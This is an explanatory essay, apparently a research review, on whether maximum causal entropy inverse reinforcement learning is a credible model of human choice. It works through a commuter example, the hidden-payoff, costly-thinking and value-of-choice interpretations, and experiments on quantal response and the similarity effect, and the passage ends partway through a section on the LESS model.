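# Is maximum causal entropy a credible account of how people act?

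## What does the maximum causal entropy model assume about a person?

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a method for working out what a person wants from a record of what they did. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) introduced it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* because they wanted a statistical model of people who have to act while information is still coming in. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation in its field.

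The method treats varied behaviour as random choice in which better actions are exponentially more likely than worse ones. Under this assumption, a commuter who takes each of two roads on half her mornings values them equally. That may be true, but she may instead be trying out the road she knows less well, or following a habit she formed years ago, without valuing the two roads equally.

### The commuter as a decision problem

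In the commuter's case, a state is everything about her situation that affects what happens next, including where she is, what time it is and how heavy the traffic is. An action is a turn she can take from there. Because the same turn sometimes ends in a jam, each action has transition probabilities, which are the chances that it leads to each possible state. A reward function gives states and actions numerical scores that represent what she wants, which might be a quick trip, low tolls or a view of the river. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, and a demonstration is a recorded sequence of the states she was in and the actions she took. The observer is whoever analyses the demonstrations, in practice an algorithm and the people who set it up.

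Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the policy that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from demonstrations of a task. For tasks such as driving well, engineers often cannot write down the reward function, but they can easily record someone doing the task. They can then use a reward function learned from the recording to train a machine, and it may still apply in situations the recording never covered. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a Google Maps system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

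Researchers also use the method to learn what a person, such as the commuter, cares about. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that this requires the inferred preferences to be right, whereas a machine can imitate the person well even with the wrong preferences.

Demonstrations alone do not determine a person's reward function. A reward of zero everywhere fits any record of commutes, because it makes every possible commute optimal. Real records also contain slips and detours that no interesting reward function would make strictly optimal. The observer therefore has to assume some link from reward to behaviour before inferring the reward.

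### Match the averages, otherwise stay random

The observer picks features, which are measurable things that might matter to the commuter, such as minutes on the road or money spent on tolls. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s, a) = θ · f(s, a), with unknown weights θ. Over a month of demonstrations, the commuter might average 24 minutes and 1.50 euros a trip. Because the reward is linear in the features, any policy with the same averages has the same expected reward as the commuter's, whatever the weights are.

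A great many policies have those averages. Ziebart and colleagues select the one that solves this problem:

maximise H = Σₜ E[ −ln π(aₜ | s₁ … sₜ, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) ]

subject to: average features under π = average features in the demonstrations

H is the causal entropy, which measures how random the actions are. An action taken with certainty adds 0 to it, an even split between two actions adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and an even split among three adds ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The observer chooses the most random policy that fits the averages. This avoids assuming any regularity in the commuter's behaviour that the averages do not require, and it also minimises the worst-case loss in predicting her actions.

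The word "causal" means that each action depends only on what the world has revealed so far. When the commuter joins the motorway at 8:00, she does not know that a lorry will break down at 8:10. An ordinary conditional model would let her choice at 8:00 depend on all the states of the morning, including the breakdown. Gleave and Toyer give an example of what goes wrong without the restriction. A traveller can take a long route that certainly ends at a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends somewhere worth −100. The shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. An older method from 2008, which uses the entropy of whole trajectories, treats the lucky outcome as something the traveller can select for a penalty of ln 2. If she discounts the future steeply enough, the method predicts that she will take the shortcut. The older method and the causal one are equivalent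 when the world holds no uncertainty.

Solving the problem takes a standard device of constrained optimisation. Attach a multiplier to each matching condition, differentiate, and set the result to zero. Differentiating the entropy leaves a term ln π, so the solution has ln π on one side and rewards on the other, and the probabilities come out as exponentials. The multipliers are the reward weights θ. Written out, the solution is a recursion:

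Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Here Q is the action value, the reward expected from taking an action now and continuing afterwards, and V is the soft value of a state. If V were the value of the best action instead, the first two lines would be value iteration, the textbook procedure for finding an optimal policy. The third line is the softmax rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. A more general version divides the values by a temperature τ, which sets how random choices are for given differences in value. The policy is then proportional to exp(Q/τ), and the soft value becomes τ ln Σ exp(Q/τ). Gleave and Toyer describe the same policy as one that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomising, and the soft values already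 include that bonus.

### Finding the weights

The algorithm begins with a guess, for instance that every weight is zero, and then repeats a cycle of three steps.

1. The backward pass starts at the last decision of the trip. There the action value is just the immediate reward, and the log of the summed exponentials gives each state its soft value. One decision earlier, the action value is the immediate reward plus the average soft value of the states to which the action might lead, weighted by their probabilities. The pass continues in this way to the start of the trip. At every state, exp(Q − V) then gives the policy.
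2. The forward pass starts from the front door and pushes probability through the policy and the transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each state and action at each moment. Multiplying these chances by the features and adding up yields the averages that a commuter with the guessed weights would produce.
3. The update moves each weight by a small step α in the direction of the mismatch: θ ← θ + α (demonstrated average − model average). If the real commuter pays less in tolls than the simulated one, the weight on tolls goes down.

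The cycle stops when the averages agree. The mismatch in the third step is also the slope of the log-likelihood, so the final weights are the ones that make the recorded actions most probable. Ziebart and colleagues note that the problem is convex, so standard gradient methods converge on these weights.

### From frequencies back to values

For a single decision, the observer can do the inference by hand. Divide the probability of one action by that of another, take the logarithm, and the soft value cancels:

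ln( π(a | s) / π(b | s) ) = ( Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ) / τ

At temperature 1, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference in their values. For a commuter who splits 50/50 between the motorway and another route, the difference is 0. For one who takes the motorway on 84 mornings out of 100, it is ln(84/16) ≈ 1.66 in the motorway's favour.

| Observed split | Difference at τ = 0.5 | Difference at τ = 1 | Difference at τ = 2 |
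|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60/40 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 84/16 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 3.32 |
| 99/1 | 2.30 | 4.60 | 9.19 |

The columns differ because an observer can infer only the ratio of the reward scale to the temperature from a person's choices. Doubling both leaves every probability in the model unchanged. A commuter who cares strongly about her route but chooses carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares little but chooses precisely. The 2010 formulation fixes the temperature at 1 by convention, so the size of the weights reflects both how much she cares and how precisely she chooses, and the observer can't tell from it how strongly she feels.

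An even split in a short record supports only the conclusion that the difference is small relative to the temperature, which is unknown. It doesn't establish indifference, even though the zero in the top row holds at any temperature. At temperature 10, a difference of 1 produces a split of about 52.5 to 47.5, and an observer would need some 1,600 mornings before that split was two standard errors from an even one.

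Differences in action value are also not the same as differences in reward, because an action's value includes everything that comes later. Rawat and Rust show that if the reward for each choice is set to the logarithm of its observed probability, the resulting reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly but may not resemble what the person wants. Only the observer's short list of features excludes such functions, so the inferred reward depends heavily on that list.

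### A junction with more choices behind one turn

One feature of the model appears only when choices come in sequence. Suppose the commuter reaches a junction. If she turns left, she takes the motorway to the office, with no further choices and a reward of 1. If she turns right, she enters the old town, where she can take any of three streets to the office, each also with a reward of 1.

The Boltzmann-rational model, a common alternative, applies the softmax rule to the values of an optimal planner. Turning left and turning right are each worth 1 to an optimal planner, so this model predicts a 50/50 split. Under maximum causal entropy, the old town has a soft value of ln(e + e + e) = 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.10, compared with 1 for the motorway. The odds of the commuter turning right are therefore three to one, a probability of 0.75.

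The result seems less odd if you count complete routes. There are four equally good ways to the office, and maximum causal entropy gives each a probability of one quarter. Three of them go right, through the old town. The Boltzmann-rational model instead gives the motorway one half and each old-town street one sixth. Lowering the temperature τ doesn't close the gap, because the soft value of the old town is 1 + τ ln 3 and the rule divides values by τ, which keeps the odds at three to one. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) contains a similar tree, in which one branch has two endings worth 1 and the other has only one. As the temperature falls towards zero, the soft policy approaches probabilities of two thirds and one third, whereas a Boltzmann policy would split evenly.

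Suppose the commuter at the same junction takes the motorway on half her mornings, and an observer who assumes maximum causal entropy infers her preferences from this. The observer scores the old-town streets at 0 and gives the motorway an unknown weight θ, starting at 0. The backward pass gives the old town a soft value of 1.10 and the motorway a value of 0, so the simulated commuter takes the motorway a quarter of the time. This is 0.25 below the demonstrated average, so with a step size of 1 the weight rises to 0.25. The next cycle gives a motorway probability of 0.30 and raises the weight to 0.45. The weight eventually converges to ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The observer therefore concludes from an even split that she prefers the motorway to any single old-town street by a fair margin, while an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that she is indifferent. Under maximum causal entropy,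 equal frequencies mean equal action values, but equal action values imply equally good roads only when the same further choices lie beyond both.

The model's bonus for further choices can outweigh real reward. In a toy problem from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025), a tenth of the actions in one place earn 1 and the rest earn −20, while every action in a second place earns −1. The action values are −0.603 for going to the first place and −0.304 for going to the second, so the softmax rule gives the second a higher probability, even though only the first offers a positive reward.

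Economists have long used the same recursion to estimate preferences from sequences of choices. Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, show that it always ranks a longer menu above a shorter one contained in it, however bad the added items. For example, a menu with one road worth 1 has a soft value of 1. Adding a road worth 0 raises the soft value to 1.31, even though a commuter who follows the softmax rule will now take the worse road 27 per cent of the time and her expected reward will drop to 0.73. Fudenberg and Strzalecki observe that people who have limited attention, or who sometimes pick the wrong item by accident, may well prefer the shorter menu. They subtract κ ln(number of options) from the value of each menu, where κ measures how much a person dislikes long menus. The maximum causal entropy recursion is the case κ = 0. At κ = 1 the premium for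 the old town disappears and the junction goes back to 50/50.

The entropy bonus has some arguments in its favour. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the whole recursion from axioms and interprets the bonus as the value of choosing an action oneself instead of having it imposed. But Pitis offers the axioms as a standard for designing artificial agents and distinguishes them from attempts to describe human choice. Skalse and Abate do offer a psychological reason. Suppose a traveller can take a direct train, or a route with several changes that is slightly faster unless she misses a connection. If she knows that she makes mistakes, she may take the direct train, though a flawless planner would not. The entropy bonus roughly captures this, because a situation with many acceptable continuations scores higher than one with a single good continuation. The fit seems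 partial at best, since the bonus adds something for each acceptable continuation but subtracts nothing for the bad ones that worry the traveller.

The size of the premium also depends on how the observer divides up the actions. If the three streets are three lanes of one street, the predicted chance of a right turn is 0.75 if the observer counts the lanes as three actions and 0.5 if the observer counts them as one.

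### What has to be true of the commuter

An observer can run the algorithm on any record, but the resulting weights describe what the commuter wants only if seven assumptions about her hold, at least roughly.

- Her sensitivity to value is exponential. At temperature 1, each extra unit of value multiplies the odds of an action by e ≈ 2.72, whether she is comparing two pleasant roads or two dreadful ones, and whatever other roads are open. That the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pitis shows that it nearly forces the exponential form. If the odds are a function ψ of the value gap alone, then chaining the odds across three options requires ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), and among increasing functions only exponentials satisfy that. Pitis also concedes that the independence fails when actions resemble one another, as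 three lanes of one street do.
- She has one temperature. She is as noisy at a familiar junction as at a strange one, and as noisy on a calm Sunday as on a Monday when she is late.
- Her randomness is fresh at every step and independent of what came before. In the economists' version, a hidden payoff attaches to each action at each moment and she takes the action with the highest total. Rawat and Rust call both the assumed distribution of these payoffs and their independence over time restrictive, and trace them to the need for computable formulas.
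- She already knows what the roads are worth. Nothing in the recursion lets her take a road in order to find out about it, or change her estimate after a bad morning.
- Her past actions have no effect except through the state she is now in. The 2010 problem in its general form lets an action depend on the whole history. The recursion drops the history once the features and the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, and Fudenberg and Strzalecki make the same simplification explicitly.
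- She plans all the way to the end of the trip, with correct beliefs. The backward pass starts from the final decision and uses the transition probabilities that the observer supplies, so her idea of how often the motorway jams has to agree with the observer's. Rawat and Rust describe the economists' counterpart of this condition as a strong assumption.
- One reward function lies behind all the demonstrations. Suppose that she takes her daughter to school through the old town on Tuesdays and Thursdays and uses the motorway on the other three days, and that the record leaves the daughter out. If each turn offers a single road and nothing further to decide, the observer finds a 60/40 split and a preference for the motorway of 0.41, which is not her preference on any day of the week.

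## Is the model a claim about people or about what an observer does not know?

The seven assumptions matter only if the observer means the model as a description of the commuter, and not everyone who uses the formula does. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, point out that the same exponential formula solves two different problems. In the first, which concerns the observer's knowledge, an observer knows only the average payoff of someone's choices and looks for the most random behaviour with that average. In the second, which concerns the person's mind, a person can process only so much information and looks for the highest average payoff within that limit.

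Economists derive the formula from reasons for acting that the observer cannot see, while Pitis derives it from the idea that being able to choose has value in itself. In their simplest versions, these accounts all give the same odds for a single decision. They differ on where the randomness comes from and whether the entropy bonus is part of the commuter's welfare, and different evidence would count against each.

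### The observer's ignorance

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed the maximum entropy principle for physics. A physicist may know the average energy of a gas without knowing what any one molecule is doing. As with the commuter, the rule is to pick the most random distribution that fits the average, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Jaynes treated this as statistical inference, not a physical theory, so the rule doesn't require assuming that molecules tend toward disorder. With no information, the rule gives every possibility equal probability. When some information is available, *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* explains, the rule bases the inference on "all and only the information available".

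Ziebart and colleagues extended the principle to actions and proved a guarantee about prediction. They measure error by log-loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the action that then happened. The loss is 0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent and 2.30 for a forecast of 10 per cent. The guarantee concerns a game in which the forecaster announces probabilities and an opponent then picks any behaviour that has the observed feature averages. The maximum causal entropy forecast minimises the worst loss the opponent can inflict, provided that the averages are right and the forecaster knows the transition probabilities.

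Suppose the commuter has three roads with tolls of 0, 1 and 2 euros, and the observer knows only that she pays 1 euro on average. The maximum entropy forecast gives each road a probability of 1/3. Its expected loss is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 a morning, however she produces that average. A bolder forecaster might give the middle road 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.22 a morning if she always takes the middle road, but 2.30 if she alternates between the free road and the 2-euro road.

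In the same example, the fitted weight on tolls is zero. An observer who treats that weight as a preference will conclude that the driver is indifferent among the three roads, when she may take the middle one every morning. The guarantee still holds, because it concerns forecasts and takes the list of features as given. The observer could add a feature for the middle road, but the theorem does not require it.

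One of the 2010 experiments shows that the model can predict actions well without correctly describing how they were chosen. Ziebart and colleagues simulated a mechanic who tests and repairs a car, and who may care about the cost to the owner, the profit and the time taken. The simulated mechanic calculated the value of each action under optimal planning, added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to it and took the action with the highest total. The model assumes a different process, but it still predicted the repairs better than a baseline that counted past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data. In this simulation and two others, a helicopter controller and a game of pursuit, they measured predictions or performance, but not how close the fitted weights came to the true ones.

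On this account, the randomness measures what the observer does not know, and the entropy term does not represent anyone's payoff. No experiment on human choice can count against the account, because bad forecasts would only show that the observer had the wrong averages, the wrong transition probabilities or a poor list of features.

### Reasons the observer cannot see

A perfect planner always takes the same action in a given situation, unless actions tie for best, but real people's actions vary in the same recorded situation. Economists explain this variation with hidden payoffs, which Rawat and Rust trace to parts of the situation that the record leaves out. For example, the commuter may have heard about roadworks on the radio or have a letter to post. If ε(a) is the hidden payoff of action a, she takes the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a), so her choice is not random from her point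 of view.

Daniel McFadden worked out the consequences for single choices in 1973, and Rust extended them to sequences of choices in 1987. Both assume the hidden payoffs are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which a draw falls below x with probability exp(−e⁻ˣ). At temperature 1 the derivation takes four steps, where Z is the sum of exp Q(b) over all actions b.

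1. The density of action a's total at x is exp(Q(a) − x) · exp(−exp(Q(a) − x)).
2. For a to win, every other total must lie below x. The payoffs are independent, so the probability of this is the product of exp(−exp(Q(b) − x)) over the other actions.
3. Multiplying the two expressions gives exp(Q(a)) · e⁻ˣ · exp(−Z e⁻ˣ).
4. Integrating over all x gives exp(Q(a)) / Z, which is the softmax rule.

By the same algebra, the entropy term is part of her welfare. If the hidden payoffs average zero across all mornings, the soft value ln Z is the average total payoff of the action she chooses. The average hidden payoff of an action on the mornings she takes it is −ln π(a), and averaging that over her choices gives the entropy. With two equally good roads, she gains an average of 0.69 a morning because she can take whichever has the higher hidden payoff that day. With an 84/16 split, the average hidden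 payoff is 0.17 on mornings she takes her usual road and 1.83 on mornings she takes the other, because she needs a strong reason to take it.

The extra value given to the old town also makes sense here, because three streets give her three chances that one of them suits. But that holds only if the hidden rewards are independent, which they would not be for three lanes of one street, because the same traffic jam affects all of them.

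The choice of the extreme-value distribution is less well supported. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, see no clear economic or psychological justification for it. Pitis cites a 1977 proof by John Yellott that, with three or more options, no other independent additive noise makes the odds between two options independent of the rest. An observer could in principle use data to tell the distributions apart, but would need a long record. Suppose that the commuter takes the better of two roads on 84 mornings in 100, and that the gap in value then triples. She would take the worse road on about 7 mornings in 1,000 if payoffs follow the extreme-value distribution, and on between 1 and 2 if they are normally distributed.

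Recording more of what she knows would be more informative. If hidden reasons explain the variation, her choices should become predictable once the record includes the radio reports and the errands. If her choices still vary when an experimenter gives her the same options twice, and she has learned nothing new in between, outside information cannot be the cause. A defender can always add passing moods to the list of hidden reasons, but then it is hard to see what would refute the account.

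### When thinking has a cost

In Ortega and Braun's account the commuter starts from a default, the probabilities p₀ with which she would act if she did not think at all, and pays to move away from it. She maximises her average payoff minus a cost:

average payoff − τ Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / p₀(a) )

and the solution is p(a) ∝ p₀(a) exp(U(a)/τ), where U(a) is the payoff of action a. The logarithm follows from three requirements. The cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the result was, it adds up over successive steps, and it is greater for less probable results. The temperature τ is now the price of thinking. When it is very high she follows the default, and when it is close to zero she finds the best road every time.

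A person who worked out the ideal amount of thinking would be solving a harder problem than the one she started with. Ortega and Braun avoid this by assuming that she does not reason about her limits. Roads come to mind at random, and when her time runs out she takes the best one so far. If two roads are equally likely to come to mind, she takes the worse road half the time after one thought, a quarter of the time after two and an eighth after three.

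This search resembles the exponential rule only loosely. It depends only on how the roads rank, so for a given number of draws she will miss a road that is an hour faster as often as one that is a minute faster. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the search and the formula shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows, but by the time the gap is small, both select the best option.

Entropy also stops being a benefit in itself. If the default is even over n options, the penalty for thinking is τ(ln n − H), which is zero when she chooses at random. Three identical streets in the old town are then worth 1 to her, not 2.10, because there is nothing to find out. With an even default at every turn, the odds at the junction return to 50/50, which is Fudenberg and Strzalecki's case of κ = 1. They are three to one only if her default gives every complete route the same weight. The assumption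 that thinking takes effort therefore supports the softmax rule for a single decision much better than it supports the full maximum causal entropy recursion.

Matějka and McKay explain where a default might come from. Their decision maker has prior beliefs about the payoffs and can ask any questions she likes, at a cost λ for each unit of uncertainty removed. In the simplest interpretation she pays per yes-or-no question. Her best strategy leads to

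P(i) = P₀(i) exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ P₀(j) exp(vⱼ/λ)

where vᵢ is the true payoff of option i, and P₀(i) is the share of occasions on which she takes it overall. The shares depend on her beliefs and on λ. They are equal, and the formula reduces to plain softmax, when the options look alike to her beforehand.

The default can badly mislead an observer who ignores it. Suppose the commuter can take a train worth 0.6 or a bus worth 1 on fast days and 0 on slow days. The two kinds of day are equally common, and λ = 1. Solving their equations gives the bus a default share of about 9 per cent, because checking is rarely worth her while. On fast days she takes the bus only 13 per cent of the time, though it is better by 0.4. An observer who assumes plain softmax and looks at those days will infer that she prefers the train by 1.9. In general, the inferred difference is off by λ ln(P₀(i)/P₀(j)). Habit is another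 plausible source of such a default.

Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the plain formula suits an agent who starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for investigating them. In their example of someone who does not start out indifferent, a person crossing a city chooses between walking and a taxi, which have both worked well before, and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle. It would be wrong to conclude that this person likes sitting in taxis.

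Rational inattention makes predictions that models of hidden payoffs do not. A traveller who knows that two buses are equally fast will ignore one of them, so adding the duplicate attracts no extra riders. Adding an option can also make people more likely to choose an existing one, which no model of hidden payoffs allows. For example, a new route may give a driver a reason to check the traffic, and what she learns may favour a road she used to pass over.

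An experimenter can also test the formula without knowing anyone's values. Suppose three buttons give different goods depending on the state of a machine. If only the first button's prize changes, the odds between the other two should stay the same. If two buttons both give a mug in one state and both give a pen in another, their odds relative to each other should be the same in both states, though not necessarily even. Higher stakes should also make choices more accurate, since multiplying every payoff by a constant has the same effect as dividing λ by that constant.

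All of this concerns a single choice. Rawat and Rust point out that extending it to sequences of choices would mean including what the person has learned so far in the state, which the maximum causal entropy recursion does not do.

### Choice as something worth having

Ordinary expected-utility theory has no place for an entropy bonus. It values a random choice at the weighted average of the outcomes, and the soft value is higher than that. Pitis's solution is to separate chance, which the world imposes, from choice, which the agent supplies. The usual axioms of expected utility govern chance. At a point of choice, Pitis adds two kinds of condition:

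- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, for the value of a menu as well as for the odds. The probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose if that action disappeared.
- Monotonicity. Better actions have higher probabilities, and improving an action never lowers the value of the menu.

With three or more actions, these conditions imply both the softmax rule and the soft value. At temperature 1, removing an action that has probability p lowers the menu's soft value by −ln(1 − p). This formula also gives the value of the old town. One street is worth 1. A second identical street, which she would take half the time, adds 0.69, and a third, which she would take a third of the time, adds 0.41. The total is 2.10, the same value that the recursion gave.

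Here the entropy bonus is part of the agent's welfare, and would remain so even if no hidden reason favoured one street over another. Pitis suggests this might be because an agent who does its own randomising can still change its mind. But Pitis concedes that the axioms assume the value of choice without explaining it, and calls the condition linking probabilities to menu values a strong assumption. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care about the entropy of their own policy.

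Pitis wrote the axioms for artificial agents and does not claim that people satisfy them. The psychologist Duncan Luce did use independence of irrelevant alternatives to model human choice, in 1959. Pitis treats including the entropy bonus as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose. An engineer is entitled to make that decision for a robot, but an observer who applies the same recursion to the commuter, and counts the bonus as part of her welfare, is deciding for her that she values her ability to choose.

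### When a fitted weight becomes a preference

Three of these accounts can be tested as psychology, if Pitis's axioms are treated as claims about people. They predict different responses to the same changes.

| Change | Hidden reasons | Costly thinking | Choice valued for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record now includes everything she knew each morning | Her choices become predictable | They still vary | They still vary |
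| She has more time to compare the roads | No change | Fewer poor choices | No prediction |
| Someone else assigns her one of three streets she knows to be identical | She loses nothing | She loses nothing | She loses 1.10 at temperature 1 |

The table has no column for the observer's-ignorance account because that account predicts nothing about her in any row. Its defenders regard this as a strength, since behaviour cannot refute a principle of inference. *Maximum Entropy Production as an Inference Algorithm*, an article about physics, describes maximum entropy as "an inference algorithm with no physical content". On this view, if a prediction fails, the assumptions behind it were wrong.

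The defence works as long as the observer only predicts. Ziebart and colleagues write that the utilities in their model "should be interpreted as potentials", meaning numbers that raise or lower the probabilities of actions until the model's averages match the observed ones. But in the same paper they propose to uncover the motives of negotiating parties and to recover agents' utilities from their behaviour. A potential describes only the observer's forecast, and calling it a utility adds the claim that the log-odds of a person's actions track what she cares about. That claim can be false however good the forecast is.

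The guarantee also doesn't cover many uses of the method. It applies only to behaviour with the observed averages under the known transition probabilities. If the city closes a bridge, both the averages and the probabilities may change. Rawat and Rust show that many reward functions imply the same behaviour on today's roads but different behaviour once the transition probabilities change, so even a forecast for the new roads depends on having found the right reward function.

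In the simulated mechanic example, a garage can use the fitted weights to predict the next repair without any theory of how mechanics choose repairs. But if the owner sees a large weight on profit and accuses a real mechanic of padding the bill, the owner is making a claim about that mechanic's motives. The mechanic may reply that the engine was making an unrecorded noise, or that there was no time to consider a cheaper repair. The owner cannot use Jaynes's principle to answer either objection.

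## Do people choose worse options as often as the model says?

The garage owner's weights are evidence about a real mechanic only if people make mistakes at roughly the rates the softmax rule predicts. At temperature 1, someone choosing between two options would take the worse one 27 per cent of the time if it is worse by 1, 12 per cent if it is worse by 2, and 0.7 per cent if it is worse by 5. An experimenter who sets the payoffs can check whether people's errors match these rates.

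### Costlier errors are rarer

People choose the worse option less often when the gap in payouts is larger, which is the direction the model predicts. Jepma, Schaaf and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents*, had 35 adults and 25 adolescents choose repeatedly between two options that paid points. The average payouts differed by 10 or 20 points, and participants had to learn from noisy results which option was better. They were less likely to choose the option with the lower average up to that point when the two averages were further apart.

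Economists have collected much of the other evidence from games, where the value of an action depends on what other people do. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, assumed that players choose noisily, favouring actions with higher expected payoffs, and expect others to do the same. A quantal response equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities that satisfies these assumptions for every player at once. Suppose two drivers each choose between a motorway, worth 3 to a driver who has it alone and 1 if both take it, and an old road that is always worth 1.5. If the other driver takes the motorway with probability p, the motorway's expected advantage is 1.5 − 2p. Players who made no errors would settle at p = 0.75, where the two roads are equally good. Under the softmax rule, the equilibrium value of p is about 0.58 at temperature 1 and about 0.71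 at temperature 0.1.

Since only the ratio of payoffs to temperature matters, raising the stakes tenfold should move these drivers from 58 to 71 per cent. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested such predictions in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) and found little support for them. A version of the theory that allowed for differences between players fitted significantly better.

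### What a good fit can show

Quantal response models often fit experimental data very well, but this may mean little. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove that such a model can reproduce any behaviour in any game if its hidden payoffs only have to average zero and be independent of one another. The same is true if the hidden payoffs all have the same distribution but may depend on one another.

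To illustrate their construction, suppose a commuter can take an old road or a motorway, and the old road is worse by 1. On nine mornings in ten the old road has a hidden advantage of 1.5, and on the tenth it has a hidden drawback of 13.5, so its hidden payoff averages zero. The motorway has no hidden payoff. The commuter therefore takes the worse road on 90 per cent of mornings, and an economist can produce any other frequency by changing the share of mornings with the advantage. The result also holds for a person choosing alone. Without further assumptions about the hidden payoffs, an economist therefore cannot infer anything about what the options are worth from the frequencies in a single situation.

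The softmax version is much more restrictive, especially with three or more actions. But Haile and colleagues point out that researchers typically estimate a new temperature for each treatment, which makes the test much weaker. They cite one study in which a single distribution of hidden payoffs accounted for changes in behaviour across treatments, and another that formally tested a fixed distribution and rejected it.

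In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded by restricting the choice probabilities directly. They required that every action have some chance of being chosen, that the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs, that raising an action's payoff make it more likely, and that better actions be more likely than worse ones. These conditions keep the finding that people make worse mistakes less often, but don't assume the exponential curve. The last condition is enough to read an even split as indifference, because the commuter would take a better road more often. It isn't enough to calculate how much better one road is from a 70/30 split, because that depends on the curve.

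A more convincing test of these models is to predict behaviour in games they weren't fitted to. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) did this with 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 two-player games. Each player had two actions, faced a new opponent every time and saw no results until the end. The researchers scored each theory by "completeness", on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same data.

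| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, with no errors | 24% |
| Quantal response equilibrium, one temperature | 76.5% |
| Softmax choice with risk aversion, assuming the opponent plays at random | 82% |
| Softmax choice with risk aversion and two steps of reasoning about a noisy opponent | 86% |
| The same, with noise that varies from game to game | 96% |

Adding payoff-sensitive noise made by far the largest difference. The last row is harder to interpret because its temperature can change with every game, which is the kind of flexibility that worried Haile and colleagues. But Zhu and colleagues made their network predict the temperature of an unseen game from its payoffs, and the advantage persisted in 500 new games with new participants. So people's noisiness varies between games, which a single temperature can't capture. The experiment couldn't test whether the odds between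 two options stay the same when a third is added, because every choice had only two options.

### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the standard objection to independence of irrelevant alternatives in 1960, and a later version about buses made it famous. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. If she doesn't care about colour, she should still drive half the time. But the softmax rule keeps the odds between the car and the red bus even and gives the blue bus the same share, so it predicts that she will drive only a third of the time. The distortion grows with the number of copies. In an example from Pitis, there are ten near-copies of one option and a single distinct alternative, all equally good, and the copies take 91 per cent of the choices.

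This is the similarity effect, in which a new option takes more choices from the options it resembles than from the others. An observer who sees her drive half the time and take each colour of bus a quarter of the time will infer that she prefers the car by ln 2 ≈ 0.69, although she is indifferent. The condition that better options are always more likely fails here too, because she chooses two equally good options at different rates. The even-split reading is therefore no more reliable than the exponential curve when options resemble one another.

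Psychologists describe two other effects in which a new option changes the relative odds of choosing the existing ones. Suppose the commuter is equally likely to choose a toll road that takes 20 minutes and costs 4 euros or a free road that takes 35 minutes.

- In the attraction effect, a new option that is clearly worse than one of the existing options makes that option more popular. The city opens a second toll road that takes 22 minutes and costs 5 euros. If 10 per cent of her trips now go to the new road, 60 per cent to the old toll road and 30 per cent to the free one, the observer's inferred preference for the old toll road rises from 0 to 0.69.
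- In the compromise effect, an option gains from being in the middle. The city instead opens an express road that takes 12 minutes and costs 9 euros. If the shares become 45 per cent for the old toll road, 25 for the free road and 30 for the express road, the inferred preference for the old toll road rises to 0.59.

The attraction effect would be evidence against every model with a fixed distribution of hidden payoffs, including the softmax rule, but Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention could allow for it.

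### The route-choice experiment

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the similarity effect on routes. They recruited 80 people online and showed each one of two grids with an obstacle in the middle. The control grid had two good, mirror-image routes, one round each side of the obstacle, and a third route through the obstacle as an attention test. The experimental grid added two more routes on the right, with the same length, number of turns and colour as the original right-hand route.

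The researchers included a control trial because they couldn't assume that people liked left and right equally. Of those who passed the attention test, 47.5 per cent went left, so the odds of left against right were about 0.90 to 1. The Boltzmann model in this study applies the softmax rule to complete routes, as maximum causal entropy does in a world without chance events. With three equally good routes on the right, it predicts that 0.90/(0.90 + 3), or 23 per cent, will go left. In the experimental trial, 15 of 37 people (41 per cent) did.

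Bobu and colleagues' alternative, called LESS, divides the weight of each route by the size of the crowd around it:

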